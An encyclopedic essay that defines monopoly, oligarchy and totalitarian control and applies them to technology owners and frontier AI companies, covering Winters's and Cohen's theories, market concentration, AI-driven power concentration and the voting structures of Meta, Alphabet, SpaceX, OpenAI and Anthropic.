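# Oligarchy in technology and finance: when a few rival companies hold concentrated power

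## What monopoly, oligarchy and totalitarian control mean

Oligarchy is rule by a few people. The word comes from the Greek for "few" and "to rule", and since Aristotle most writers have used it to mean rule by a few rich people. Historians apply it to ancient cities such as Athens under the Thirty Tyrants, and political scientists to modern states such as Russia and Indonesia. Recently, people have also begun to apply it to technology and finance. In his farewell address in January 2025, President Joe Biden warned that an oligarchy was taking shape in the United States, with help from what he called a "tech-industrial complex".

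The word "oligarchy" fits companies awkwardly because they are rivals that poach each other's staff and undercut each other's prices. But a few competitors can hold most of the power without any of them commanding the others. This is called multipolar concentration.

Much of the current debate is about frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of ability. In August 2026, TMTPost's *四位掌权者，四种命运* ("Four holders of power, four fates") listed four American ones: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which has merged with the rocket company SpaceX. Other counts differ. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, saw two leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI, while Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasted three American champions with dozens of strong Chinese developers such as DeepSeek.

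The terms monopoly, oligarchy and totalitarian control differ in which aspects of power they specify: how much power those at the top hold over everyone else, how many independent centres share it, and how much of life it reaches. A centre is an actor that can take major decisions without another actor's consent. "Monopoly" specifies only the number of centres, and only within a single market. "Oligarchy" means that a few people share a great deal of power over the rest, but it leaves open how much of life that power reaches, while "totalitarian control" specifies the amount of power, the number of centres and the reach.

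### Power, and why a monopolist need not rule

Most later writers borrow their definition of power from the German sociologist Max Weber. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization, Part III. Economy and Society*, Weber (1922) defined it as the probability that an actor in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on. Power in this sense comes in degrees, and it can rest on money, weapons, office or charm.

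Weber himself thought this too broad to be very useful, since almost any quality can let a person impose his will in some situation. So he defined a narrower concept, *Herrschaft* (translated as "imperative control"), as the probability that a given group of people will obey a command with a given content. He called this control authority when the people subject to it accept it as legitimate.

A monopoly is a market with one seller, or with one seller strong enough to set terms without fear of rivals. A monopolist has power in the broad sense, but Weber denied that this alone gives it authority. He classed the ability to dictate terms of exchange with the influence that comes from erotic attractiveness or skill at sport. In his example, a big bank that can force other banks into a cartel is still bargaining with them. It has authority over them only if its managers can give them orders, expect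 obedience whatever the orders are, and supervise the results.

The line between bargaining from a strong position and ruling isn't sharp. Weber noted that ordinary debt can turn by small steps into debt slavery, but he still placed cases on either side of the line. In his view, a Bedouin chief who takes a levy from every caravan passing his stronghold rules, because he has followers who compel payment. An employer also rules his workers, because they follow his orders on the shop floor, even though they took the job freely. A company can therefore rule its workforce while only bargaining, from a very strong position, with its customers.

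AT&T, for example, ran most of the American telephone system for most of the twentieth century, and callers who disliked its terms usually had no alternative. But it had no control over how they voted, worshipped or earned a living. It also couldn't stop the government from bringing an antitrust suit, which ended with AT&T giving up its local telephone companies in 1984.

A market with a few sellers instead of one is an oligopoly. The standard example is General Motors, Ford and Chrysler, which together sold most American cars in the 1950s. Like "monopoly", the word describes trade and doesn't imply that the sellers also govern anyone.

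### Oligarchy, and why oligarchs can be enemies

In the *Politics*, Aristotle first sorts governments by how many people rule and in whose interest. When one, a few or many rule for the common good, the government is a kingship, an aristocracy or a constitutional government, respectively. When they rule for themselves, it is a tyranny, an oligarchy or a democracy. Aristotle used "democracy" to mean rule by the poor in their own interest.

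He then tested the scheme on two imaginary cities, one ruled by a rich majority and the other by a poor minority that was stronger than the rich. Classifying them by the number of rulers would make the first a democracy and the second an oligarchy, which he thought plainly wrong. He concluded that the number of rulers is incidental, since the rich just happen to be few everywhere. A city is an oligarchy when people rule because of their wealth. Modern theory, especially that of the political scientist Jeffrey Winters, still treats wealth as central to oligarchy.

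Aristotle later says that giving supreme power to the one best man would be *more* oligarchical than giving it to a few good men, since it shuts more people out of office. This is fair as a measure of exclusion, but going from five rulers to one hardly changes the number of people with no say. It is a very large change for the four who lost their places, and perhaps for anyone who had been able to play the five off against each other.

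The members of an oligarchy don't have to get along, as Russia in the 1990s shows. After the Soviet Union dissolved, a few businessmen gained control of much of the country's energy, metals and banking. In 1996 a group of them paid for much of Boris Yeltsin's presidential campaign because they feared that the Communists would win, and a Communist government might have taken their property. The next year, with that danger past, they fought each other over a stake in Svyazinvest, the state telephone holding company. The losing side used its television channels and newspapers to attack the winner and the ministers who had run the auction.

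### Autocracy, and why an autocrat need not be totalitarian

Autocracy is rule by one person or one unified leadership, however much or little it controls. A committee whose members need one another's consent counts as one centre of power, so the Soviet Union still had only one after Stalin died in 1953 and the highest officials of the Communist Party took over as a group.

The political scientists Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski linked autocracy to totalitarian rule. Friedrich and Brzezinski (1969), in *The General Characteristics of Totalitarian Dictatorship*, described the autocrat as a ruler accountable only to himself, and totalitarian dictatorship as "the adaptation of autocracy to twentieth-century industrial society". They recognised it by six features, which Bäcker and Rak (2021), in *Challenging the theoretical framework of the totalitarian syndrome*, set out in detail:

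1. an official ideology that covers every important part of life and promises a perfect final state of mankind;
2. a single mass party, typically under one leader, with no more than about a tenth of the population in it;
3. terror by the party and the secret police, against arbitrarily chosen groups as well as real enemies;
4. a nearly complete monopoly of mass communication;
5. a nearly complete monopoly of weapons;
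6. central direction of the whole economy.

Friedrich at first listed five features of totalitarianism. Brzezinski, then his student, persuaded him to add a sixth, control of the economy, after a conference in 1953. The features are supposed to work as a set, so that having one or two of them, even in extreme form, doesn't make a regime totalitarian.

That rule has caused problems. Friedrich and Brzezinski counted Fascist Italy, if only as a borderline case, although its army stayed independent of the party and its economy remained largely in private hands. The historian Carl Schorske complained in 1958 that they had forced the facts to fit their model. Bäcker and Rak take his review to suggest that it would be better to compare regimes by degree of totalitarianism than to classify each one as totalitarian or not. Leonard Schapiro, a historian of Russia, pointed out that every government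 that wants to stay in power tries to control weapons, so the fifth feature does not distinguish totalitarian regimes from others. Bäcker and Rak add that Friedrich and Brzezinski never set a threshold for any feature. They conclude that the checklist is a poor tool for classifying regimes, which seems right, though it is still a useful list of what total control would require.

In *The Origins of Totalitarianism*, the philosopher Hannah Arendt distinguishes tyranny from totalitarianism by what happens to private life. Tyranny cuts the political ties between people, so that they can no longer act together, but it leaves them their families, their work and their thoughts. Totalitarian domination "destroys private life as well". Tyrants use terror to put down opposition, so it should ease once the opposition is gone, whereas totalitarian terror becomes total precisely when nobody is left to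 oppose it. Brooker's *Non Democratic Regimes* reports that Arendt counted as totalitarian only Germany from 1938 to 1945, the Soviet Union after 1929, and the Eastern European regimes that the Soviet Union set up after the war.

By the 1980s, Brooker writes, historians had found that even Hitler's Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union had far from total control over society, especially over what people believed. Local Nazi leaders could make townspeople come to meetings and feign enthusiasm, but both sides largely knew it was a charade. Friedrich and Brzezinski themselves allowed for "islands of separateness", such as churches and universities, where a person could keep some distance from the regime. So it is safer to treat reach as a scale, with totalitarian control at the far end, which a few regimes approached but apparently none attained.

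Most autocrats never come close to totalitarian control. The standard example is Francisco Franco's Spain, where people who stayed out of politics could mostly get on with their lives. The sociologist Juan Linz coined his concept of an "authoritarian" regime for it in 1964, and he and Stepan restate the concept in *Problems of Democratic Transition and Consolidation*. Such a regime tolerates some political pluralism and often a good deal of social and economic pluralism, much of it older than the regime. It has a mentality rather than the elaborate ideology of a totalitarian regime, and it doesn't keep the population permanently mobilised. Its leader, or occasionally a small group, acts within unwritten but fairly predictable limits.

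Critics in Spain objected that Franco's early years looked much more totalitarian than that. In *Totalitarian and Authoritarian Regimes*, Linz granted that the regime had totalitarian tendencies while Germany and Italy dominated Europe, but replied that it had some pluralism from the start. The example is clearest from the late 1940s on.

Linz and Stepan also excluded the 42 countries that were steadily democratic from 1978 to 1987 and found that only nine of the remaining 125 had the worst possible score for political rights and civil liberties in every year. That score is a crude stand-in for totalitarian rule, but such rule was probably rare even among these 125 countries.

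### The combinations

If the three questions really are separate, history should supply a case for each combination of answers. It nearly does.

| Power over everyone else | Independent centres | Reach into life | Case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limited | One | Narrow | AT&T before 1984 (monopoly) |
| Limited | Several | Narrow | General Motors, Ford and Chrysler in the 1950s (oligopoly) |
| Limited | One | Wide | The company town of Pullman, near Chicago, in the 1880s |
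| Limited | Several | Wide | The Dutch "pillars", about 1920 to 1960 |
| Great | Several | Narrow | Russia's business oligarchs, 1996 and 1997 (oligarchy) |
| Great | One | Narrow | Franco's Spain from the late 1940s (autocracy) |
| Great | One | Wide | Stalin's Soviet Union after 1929 (totalitarian control) |
| Great | Several | Wide | Hitler's Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union side by side, 1938 to 1941 |

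An organisation can reach into many parts of people's lives without having total control over them. The Pullman company, which built railway carriages, also owned its workers' houses, their shops and the church building. But workers could leave if they could bear to lose their jobs, and in 1898 the Illinois Supreme Court ordered the company to sell the town. The Dutch pillars were networks of Catholic, Protestant and socialist organisations. In 1950 a Dutch Catholic could attend a Catholic school, join a Catholic trade union and read a Catholic newspaper, but no pillar could govern the country without the others.

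The Russian row is the least certain. After Vladimir Putin came to power, he had several of the oligarchs arrested and drove others abroad, which suggests that the state may have held more of the power all along.

The last row combines totalitarian control with rival centres of power. Inside one country this is impossible by definition, because totalitarian rule leaves no independent organisation standing. The combination appears only when we look at a whole continent, where two such states faced each other and neither commanded the other. The number of centres therefore depends on where one draws the boundary. A world with several rulers can be multipolar even if each ruler's own subjects live under an autocracy.

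### One, two or many powers

International relations scholars classify systems of states by the number of centres of power. A system is unipolar when one state has no competitor, bipolar when two states hold most of the power, and multipolar when three or more do. The Cold War was bipolar, and the years after 1991 were unipolar under the United States. Europe after Napoleon was multipolar, and its great powers met regularly to manage their quarrels.

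A "pole" has less control than a ruler. The United States had no equal in the 1990s, yet small states still defied it. Polarity also doesn't describe how a great power treats its own people. During the Cold War, one pole was a democracy and the other a one-party state. Scholars have long disagreed about how many poles are best for peace. Kenneth Waltz thought it was two, because each power watches the other closely and adjusts quickly. Others have argued for one or for many, and Bruce Bueno de Mesquita holds that the statistical link between polarity and conflict is weak.

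*What is a Singleton?* (2005), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. In a unipolar world, by contrast, other states can still refuse the dominant state's demands. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

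A singleton could be a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. Bostrom also allows for one without a government, in which everyone follows a single moral code that rewards those who keep it and is strict enough to make the world act as a unit. Such a singleton could contain any number of independent agents with their own goals. In terms of the three questions, a singleton has one centre of power, which is supreme, but the concept leaves open how much of daily life that centre touches and who controls it. A few rival powers could therefore become a singleton by agreement, if the agreement were effectively enforced.

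### Measuring concentration in a market

Economists have a number for how concentrated a market is, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI). To get it, take each firm's market share in per cent, square it, and add up the squares. With four firms at 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

Squaring the shares gives large firms extra weight. The leader here has four times the smallest firm's share, so it contributes sixteen times as much to the index. The index reaches its maximum of 10,000 when one firm has the whole market and is near zero when the market is split among many tiny firms.

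The result is easier to interpret when converted to a number of equal-sized firms. If *n* firms are all the same size, each has a share of 100/*n*, and the index is *n* × (100/*n*)², or 10,000/*n*. Ten equal firms therefore give 1,000, the case that the Minneapolis Fed's *A widget example of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2000) works through. An index of 3,000 means that this market, which has four firms, is as concentrated as one with 10,000/3,000, or about 3.3, equal-sized firms.

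American regulators treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800 points, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, so five equal firms (2,000) would exceed the threshold but six (1,667) would not. In a highly concentrated market, regulators presume that a merger adding more than 100 points is likely to increase market power. A merger of two firms with shares *a* and *b* adds 2*ab*, so if the two smallest firms in the example merged, the index would rise by 2 × 20 × 10 = 400, to 3,400.

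The index is limited as a measure of rule because its formula uses only market shares. If every firm's sales grew a thousandfold, the index would not change. It would be 3,000 whether the four firms made chewing gum or ran the only computer systems that hospitals and ministries can operate on. The formula also assumes that the four firms are independent of one another. Most importantly, it counts rivals inside the market but nobody outside it. Splitting the largest firm into two equal halves would lower the index to 2,200, equivalent to about 4.5 equal firms, and customers might well get better prices. The index would still leave out workers whose jobs all five firms are automating.

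### Extreme concentration through AI

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs focus their definition on the people who lose power. They take their concept of power from Weber and call a concentration of power extreme when it meets three conditions. First, AI enables "a single actor or small group of actors" to acquire the power, which may be economic, political, military or control over what people know and believe. Second, the actor or group uses it to "severely disempower a majority of people". Third, the disempowerment becomes entrenched in the structure of society, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

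Each component could come about in several ways. An actor might acquire power through better access to advanced models. Its lead could build up gradually, open suddenly when AI starts to improve itself, or come from stealing or seizing someone else's system. An actor could also gain power by controlling scarce chips and data centres, or through a market structure that lets a developer keep almost all of the profit from its AI even if everybody can use it. Disempowerment could take the form of a coup, mass unemployment, automated surveillance or control over what people can read.

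"A single actor or small group" covers both autocracy and oligarchy. This is defensible in a definition of harm, since a person who has lost all say may not much care how many people took it. But it is a drawback in the third component, where only some of the mechanisms that Stead and Hobbs list need a single winner. They point out that heads of state have always depended on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could turn on them, and company leaders on boards and executives. Loyal AI systems could make such people unnecessary, which would concentrate power in one person at the top of each state or company. A self-reinforcing lead in AI that rivals can never close likewise entrenches whoever is ahead.

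Competition among a few companies could block the routes to entrenchment that need a single winner, yet do nothing to stop people from becoming redundant or society from becoming dependent on AI. Ordinary people have had a stake in their societies partly because others needed their labour, purchases and military service. If machines take over that work, people lose this leverage whether one company owns the machines or four rivals do. A society that can no longer function without AI can also depend on several rival suppliers as completely as on one.

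## The view that technology owners already form an oligarchy

Some scholars and politicians think that the United States already has an oligarchy that includes the owners of its largest technology companies, such as Elon Musk of SpaceX, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. On this view, these men personally control their companies, have fortunes large enough to influence politics, and run systems that most people can hardly avoid using. Competition between them changes little for everyone else, and a newcomer who broke into the market would join the oligarchy without giving the public any more say.

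### Oligarchs as defenders of wealth

The theory behind this view comes from Jeffrey Winters's *Oligarchy* (2011), which defines oligarchs as people who "command and control massive concentrations of material resources" and can use them to protect or increase their own wealth and social position. Political office alone does not make someone an oligarch under this definition, and a billionaire who has never stood for election can be one. Julie Cohen's *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* (2025) bases its account of technology owners on Winters's definition.

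Winters also distinguishes capitalists, who use their money in business with political side effects, from oligarchs, who use theirs in politics with economic effects. The same person can be both. Musk acts as a capitalist when he builds a rocket factory. He acted as an oligarch when he spent more than $250 million on the 2024 elections, at least if the spending helped to protect or enlarge his fortune.

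Winters calls the political work of keeping a fortune "wealth defence". The owner of a great fortune can lose it all at once to a rival lord or a revolutionary government, or a little each year to the tax collector. Which of these dangers matters most depends on who holds the means of force and on whether oligarchs rule singly or together. Winters distinguishes four types on this basis:

| Type | Who holds the means of force | Do oligarchs rule? | Case |
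| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warring | Each oligarch, for himself | Singly, each over his own territory | Castle-holding lords in medieval Europe |
| Ruling | The oligarchs as a group | Together, through shared institutions | Medieval Italian city-states such as Venice |
| Sultanistic | One oligarch | One rules, and protects the wealth of the others | Indonesia under Suharto, 1967 to 1998 |
| Civil | The state, under the rule of law | Not directly | The United States |

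A warring oligarch spends much of his wealth on soldiers because nobody else will guard his land. Courts and police guard a civil oligarch's property. The remaining danger is that the same state will tax him, so he spends money on lawyers, accountants and lobbyists instead of soldiers.

Real countries can fall between the four types or move from one to another. Cohen notes that Winters puts ancient Athens partway between the ruling and civil types. Indonesia's oligarchs outlasted Suharto and now defend their wealth through institutions they control together. Russia moved in the opposite direction, since no ruler controlled the businessmen who fought over Svyazinvest in 1997, but Vladimir Putin can protect or ruin any of them.

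American technology owners are closest to the civil type. They employ bodyguards but not armies, and they go to court when the government threatens their property. Cohen considers them a hybrid because each also decides what happens on his own platform, like a sultan, and they sometimes act together like ruling oligarchs, as when their companies jointly remove terrorist content. The sultanistic label seems a loose fit, though. Suharto mattered to other rich Indonesians because he commanded the army and could guarantee their property. Zuckerberg can close a rival's Instagram account, but nobody depends on him to protect their wealth.

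A real move towards sultanistic oligarchy would come through the government, if American owners came to need a president's favour to keep what they have. They would still be oligarchs, but they would no longer be the most powerful people in the country. Henry Farrell, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, sees signs of such a move. In a discussion published by the Harvard Kennedy School, he compared the United States with Russia, where a business needed a protector in the government or in organised crime.

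In *The Blind Spot* (2026), Winters argues that the rich now dominate through democracy. According to the review in Prospect, he thinks the very rich benefit when voters fight one another over culture, crime and public services, because these "horizontal" contests draw attention away from the "vertical" one between the rich and everyone else. His main evidence concerns taxes. In 1973 Richard Jaffe, an investigator for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), obtained a list of prominent Americans who kept money at Castle Bank in the Bahamas. President Nixon appointed a tax lawyer, Donald Alexander, to head the IRS that year. In less than four years, Alexander ended all but one of the 483 criminal tax cases against oligarchs that his staff were preparing for trial, and Jaffe faced a series of inquiries.

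Since then an industry of advisers has grown up around wealth defence. They now favour the large partnership, a private agreement among many parties, so complicated that the IRS almost never fully untangles it. Prospect's reviewer puts the chance of beating an IRS investigation this way at 99.95 per cent. This is good evidence that the very rich can defeat the IRS on tax, but researchers disagree about whether they get the policies they want on other subjects.

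Winters's typical oligarch is discreet, but technology owners quarrel on social media, race one another into space and appear beside presidents. He calls this visibility "a harbinger of its vulnerability", because people find it easier to oppose power they can see. The reviewer's examples are the executives who attended Donald Trump's inauguration in 2025: Musk, Zuckerberg, Brin, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Sundar Pichai of Google. The list mixes owners with a hired manager, Pichai, who is very rich but whose authority over Google comes with a job that Brin and Page could take away.

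### Michels and the iron law

People sometimes support the charge of oligarchy by citing the "iron law of oligarchy", which is a different claim. The sociologist Robert Michels proposed it in *Political Parties* (1911) after studying Europe's socialist parties, above all the German Social Democrats. These parties believed in equality and had rules to keep power with the members, yet the same few leaders ran them year after year.

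Michels, who wrote "Who says organization, says oligarchy", thought that size was the cause. Thousands of party members can't meet to settle every question, so they delegate the daily work to officials. The officials learn how to negotiate, run the party's press and handle its money. Ordinary members don't, so they soon can't easily replace the officials. The leaders also come to like their positions and use the party's organization to keep them.

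A party secretary on a modest salary can be an oligarch in Michels's sense, but only within his organisation. Oligarchy in organisations also seems to be a tendency rather than a law. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset and two colleagues described an American printers' union in which two internal parties regularly competed for office and replaced each other.

Winters's theory predicts that a leader who loses his money will lose his power too, while Michels's predicts that he will keep it for as long as the organisation can't do without him. The difference matters here because some of the people who run AI companies hold power through their shares and others mostly through their position.

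### Cohen's account of technology owners

Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown University, accepts Winters's definition but thinks wealth defence is only half of what civil oligarchs do. They also practise what she calls "wealth offence", using investments closed to ordinary people to multiply their own wealth. Her examples are hedge funds, private equity and start-up financing, which together hold over $2 trillion. The start-up market matters most for her argument because founders bargain there over who will control their companies.

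A company that raises money from the public normally sells shares with votes attached, so its founders get richer but have to answer to more people. Dual-class shares let founders avoid that accountability by keeping a class of shares with many votes each and selling the public a class with few or none. Lawyers first designed the structure for closely held firms in trades such as publishing. In the 1980s companies used it to fend off hostile takeovers, and around 2000 technology founders adopted it to stay in charge after a stock-market listing. Venture investors could refuse such terms, but Cohen points out that many of them benefit from the arrangement.

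Dual-class shares are becoming more common. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures compiled by the finance professor Jay Ritter, which show that 41 per cent of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous four and a half decades. Returns give shareholders a reason to accept this. Since 1980, dual-class technology companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may not be the cause, since the founders of the most promising companies are probably the ones who can insist on keeping their votes.

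Cohen also points out that government agencies, schools, newspapers and multinational firms store their files on a few companies' computers and run on their software. The owner of such a system gets detailed, constantly updated data about what people do on it, and can change what they are able to do by changing the code. The railway and oil magnates of the late nineteenth century also controlled things that everybody needed, but they had no comparable data and didn't reach billions of people around the world. In *Tech Elites Don't Just Evade the State, They Change It*, a review of her article, Cofone (2026) describes the result as governance moving from public law into private infrastructure.

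Max Weber's distinction between bargaining and ruling helps to gauge the owners' power. A company that sets a high price for cloud storage is bargaining, while one that writes rules for millions of sellers, checks whether they comply and shuts out those who don't is much closer to ruling. The sellers can still leave, so the owner's power over them depends on how much they would lose by leaving. Cohen also writes that the owners "can tank economies, sway elections, and sow chaos", but this claim about what they could do if they tried is much harder to establish than their control of their own companies.

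The last part of her explanation concerns regulation, which normally influences a company's leaders indirectly. A regulator fines the company, the shareholders lose money, and the board removes the chief executive or makes him change course. If the chief executive controls the votes, the fine leads to neither result. American law seldom holds officers personally liable when their companies break regulations, and in technology cases prosecutors rarely use the doctrine that would let them charge senior officers. A federal statute also protects platforms from most claims over what their users post. Because governments rely on the companies' services, they often bargain with them privately when they could enforce the law.

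In 2019 Facebook settled a privacy case with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The company had to create an independent privacy committee, and Zuckerberg had to certify personally every quarter that the company was complying. Rohit Chopra, a commissioner who dissented, argued that the settlement left Zuckerberg's power undiminished. In 2023 the FTC alleged that the company had repeatedly violated the order.

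Competition law has a related weakness. "Antitrust is not personal", Cohen said in the Harvard Kennedy School discussion, meaning that the government brings antitrust cases against companies, not their owners. When the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911, John D. Rockefeller received shares in all the successor companies, and his fortune grew.

She adds that technology owners behave differently from older business leaders, who fought new rules but usually came to accept them as necessary for a stable system. Technology owners tend to see themselves as misunderstood idealists and treat ordinary regulation as a threat to human progress, so they try to change the state itself. Her main example is the Department of Government Efficiency, through which Musk cut and reorganised federal agencies in 2025.

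Apple is a problem for this explanation because it has no controlling founder, as Cohen acknowledges, and each of its shares carries one vote. Yet in March 2024 the European Commission began investigating whether Apple, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta had failed to comply with its new rules on digital markets, and a year later it fined Apple €500 million. A rich company with good lawyers can evidently resist regulators without an oligarch in charge. Founder control probably makes defiance safer for the founder, but it isn't the main reason large companies are hard to govern.

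### Who can overrule whom

If power in these companies is personal, each of them should have someone whom nobody else inside it can overrule. The place to look is the shares. Suppose that a founder holds all the shares with ten votes each, that these make up a fraction *e* of the company, and that the public holds the rest with one vote each. The founder's part of the vote is then

10*e* / (10*e* + 1 − *e*) = 10*e* / (1 + 9*e*)

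This exceeds one half when *e* is greater than 1/11, so a founder can outvote everybody else while owning just over 9 per cent of the company.

In 2025 Zuckerberg owned about 13 per cent of Meta and held about 61 per cent of the votes, close to what the formula gives. The board can legally dismiss him as chief executive, but he can elect or remove any director, so he could replace the board. Other shareholders have repeatedly proposed giving every share one vote, and his votes have defeated each proposal.

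Alphabet has a third class of shares with no votes, which lets it issue new shares without reducing the voting power of its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. In 2025 the two owned roughly 6 per cent of the company between them and had slightly more than half of the votes. They can outvote all the other shareholders when they agree, but neither has a majority alone, so the other shareholders would decide the outcome if they disagreed.

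SpaceX's merger with xAI also brought it the social network X. Cohen wrote in 2025 that SpaceX's two classes of shares left Musk in effective control. According to filings with the Federal Communications Commission before the merger, he held close to 80% of the vote.

OpenAI's board had formal control of the company in November 2023 but could not keep its chief executive out after dismissing him. The company was then controlled by a non-profit whose board had no duty to make money for investors. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman because, it said, he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Altman had no block of votes to fight back with, but Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered jobs to him and to any staff who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker,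 2026) recounts that Altman was back four days after his dismissal and that most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about the safety of OpenAI's products.

The board had the right to overrule Altman, but it lacked power in Weber's sense, the ability to get one's way despite resistance. Altman won because the investors and the staff, many of whom expected to sell shares soon, thought that the company would be worth far less without him. He did not win by spending a fortune, so the episode doesn't fit Winters's theory very well. Michels would have recognised him as a leader whom the organisation could not easily replace. This kind of power has a limit that Zuckerberg's lacks, because Altman would probably have lost if the employees had been willing to stay without him.

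In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 per cent of the corporation. Stokel-Walker reports that under an agreement with California's attorney general the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business. The foundation's safety committee can also stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's safety thresholds.

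Normally, though, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee has to step in if it disagrees. Many people sit on both the foundation's board and the company's. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for such people "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, the safety committee's chair, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a foundation director since September 2026, attends the company's board meetings but has no vote.

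Anthropic splits control between its founders and a trust. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before its stock-market listing in November, describes a single Class F share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. A company owned by seven of the founders holds that share. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single Class T share, which lets its trustees elect and remove most of the directors. Neither share pays its holder anything. Members of the public buy Class A shares, which have one vote each and together carry at most 49.9 per cent of the votes. Class N shares, held mostly by business partners, have no votes except where the law requires them.

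According to Wise's *Anthropic IPO Live* (2026), a majority of the members of the founders' company decides how the Class F share votes, so any four of the seven are enough. The members are Dario Amodei (the chief executive), his sister Daniela, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. If they can't reach a majority, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares, and it lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining, as Lichtenberg explains. Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes before the listing, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

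Joining a company early or holding a senior post doesn't guarantee a place in the group that controls it. Ben Mann has been at Anthropic since its founding in 2021, and the company still calls him a co-founder, but he has no part in the Class F vote. Dina (2026) adds in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that each of the seven founders can name ranked successors and keep the names confidential.

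The trust is the main check on the founders. One purpose of the trust, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, is to make the company's leaders assess the dangers of new models carefully when they might prefer to be first to market. Under the original design, described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees elected one of five directors, rising in stages to three. They now elect four of seven, and the founders' votes normally decide the other three. According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, so they can act only by choosing directors and giving advice.

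It is hard to tell how independent the trust would be in a crisis. Trustees elect their own successors, but the founders helped choose the first ones. As of early October 2026, Anthropic had not published the trust agreement. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) presumes that the agreement gives a large majority of shareholders some way to dissolve the trust. One of the trust's four board seats was empty at that time, so its appointees were three of the six directors. The rules then let the chief executive break ties unless he had a conflict of interest.

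| Company | Who chooses the board | Who inside the company can overrule the chief executive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Nobody, since he is chief executive |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin, if they agree | Page and Brin |
| SpaceX | Musk | Nobody, since he is chief executive |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The foundation's directors, on paper |
| Anthropic | The trust (four seats) and the founders (three) | A majority of the board, on paper |

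One man controls Meta, another controls SpaceX, and two men control Alphabet if they stay united. The claim that individuals hold the power is weakest for OpenAI and Anthropic, which Parekh counted as the two leaders in AI. Their chief executives could in principle lose their jobs at any time. But when OpenAI's board tried to dismiss its chief executive, the attempt failed within a week, and Anthropic's trustees and directors have never tried to dismiss theirs.

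### Whether "oligarch" is only an insult

Critics of this view suspect that its supporters are only using "oligarch" as an insult for rich people they dislike. A commentary in Fortune (2022) took Aristotle's term "oligarchy" to mean rule by bad people and concluded that the "oligopolists" of technology are not oligarchs in this sense. That reading leaves out what Aristotle thought essential, that oligarchs rule because of their wealth.

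Winters's definition is morally neutral. His examples, as Prospect quotes them, include George Soros, who gives mostly to Democrats, and Timothy Mellon, who gives mostly to Republicans. The definition excludes many powerful people, such as generals, senators and most chief executives, who would have little power without their posts.

The critics have a stronger case when they object that the definition is too broad. Winters counts as an oligarch anyone who can use his resources to defend his wealth, which includes every billionaire, even one who takes no part in politics. Cohen's test is stricter because she also requires that the wealth bring an advantage within the political system that other people can't escape. Musk is a strong candidate under that test because he paid for much of a winning presidential campaign and then received authority over agencies that regulate his companies. The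 case is harder to make for Page, who controls as much computing power as almost anyone but has mostly stayed out of public life.

Anthropic's founders are an odd case on either test. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares in the company, and Lichtenberg notes that they could give away 98 per cent without losing their say over the controlling vote. They are oligarchs more clearly in Michels's sense than in Winters's, because they would still command one of the most valuable companies in the world but are not obviously defending their wealth if they give most of it away.

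### Whether owners who quarrel can rule

Technology owners are often at odds. Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to set up a competitor. Apple cost Meta billions of dollars in advertising revenue by letting iPhone users refuse to be tracked by other companies' apps. These conflicts make it seem unlikely that the owners decide together how to run the country.

Winters's theory doesn't require oligarchs to cooperate. Warring oligarchs are still oligarchs even though they kill one another. Civil oligarchs don't govern as a group, but each relies on the same property laws and gains when the tax authority is weak. When a billionaire hires a lobbyist to protect a tax exemption, rivals who use the exemption benefit too.

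Cohen suspects there is more unity than this. The very rich of many countries invest in the same private funds and use the same wealth managers, which she thinks may be giving them a sense of common interest. In the Harvard Kennedy School discussion, she said technology owners "all seem to know one another, and sometimes they work in concert". This is thin evidence, since Altman and Musk founded OpenAI together and know each other well but are not allies.

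A more modest version of the view holds up: the owners form an oligarchy wherever their interests coincide, mainly over property and taxes. The theory predicts much less about matters that divide them, such as which company wins a military contract or which safety rules should bind them all. When the owners can't agree on these, someone else has to decide, and therefore has a power that the owners lack.

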